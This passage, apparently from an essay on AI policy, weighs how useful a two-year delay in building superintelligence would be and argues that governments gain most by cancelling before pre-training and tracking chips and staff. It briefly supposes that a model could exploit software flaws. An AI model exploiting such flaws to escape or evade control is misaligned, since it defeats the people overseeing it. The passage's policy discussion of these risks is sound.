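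The value of that time depends on what people do with it. Two years might be enough to repair the software flaws that a model could exploit, or to negotiate a stronger treaty. Barnett's colleagues at MIRI think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. If so, a two-year delay is useful mainly for arranging a longer one.

Barnett's argument is strongest for a government that has not yet started pre-training. A government that already has the model can no longer take his advice, and adding even a few months to the rebuild time may be worth the money. One that cancels before pre-training can spend the same money on accounting for its chips and staff, which it knows how to do because they can be counted.
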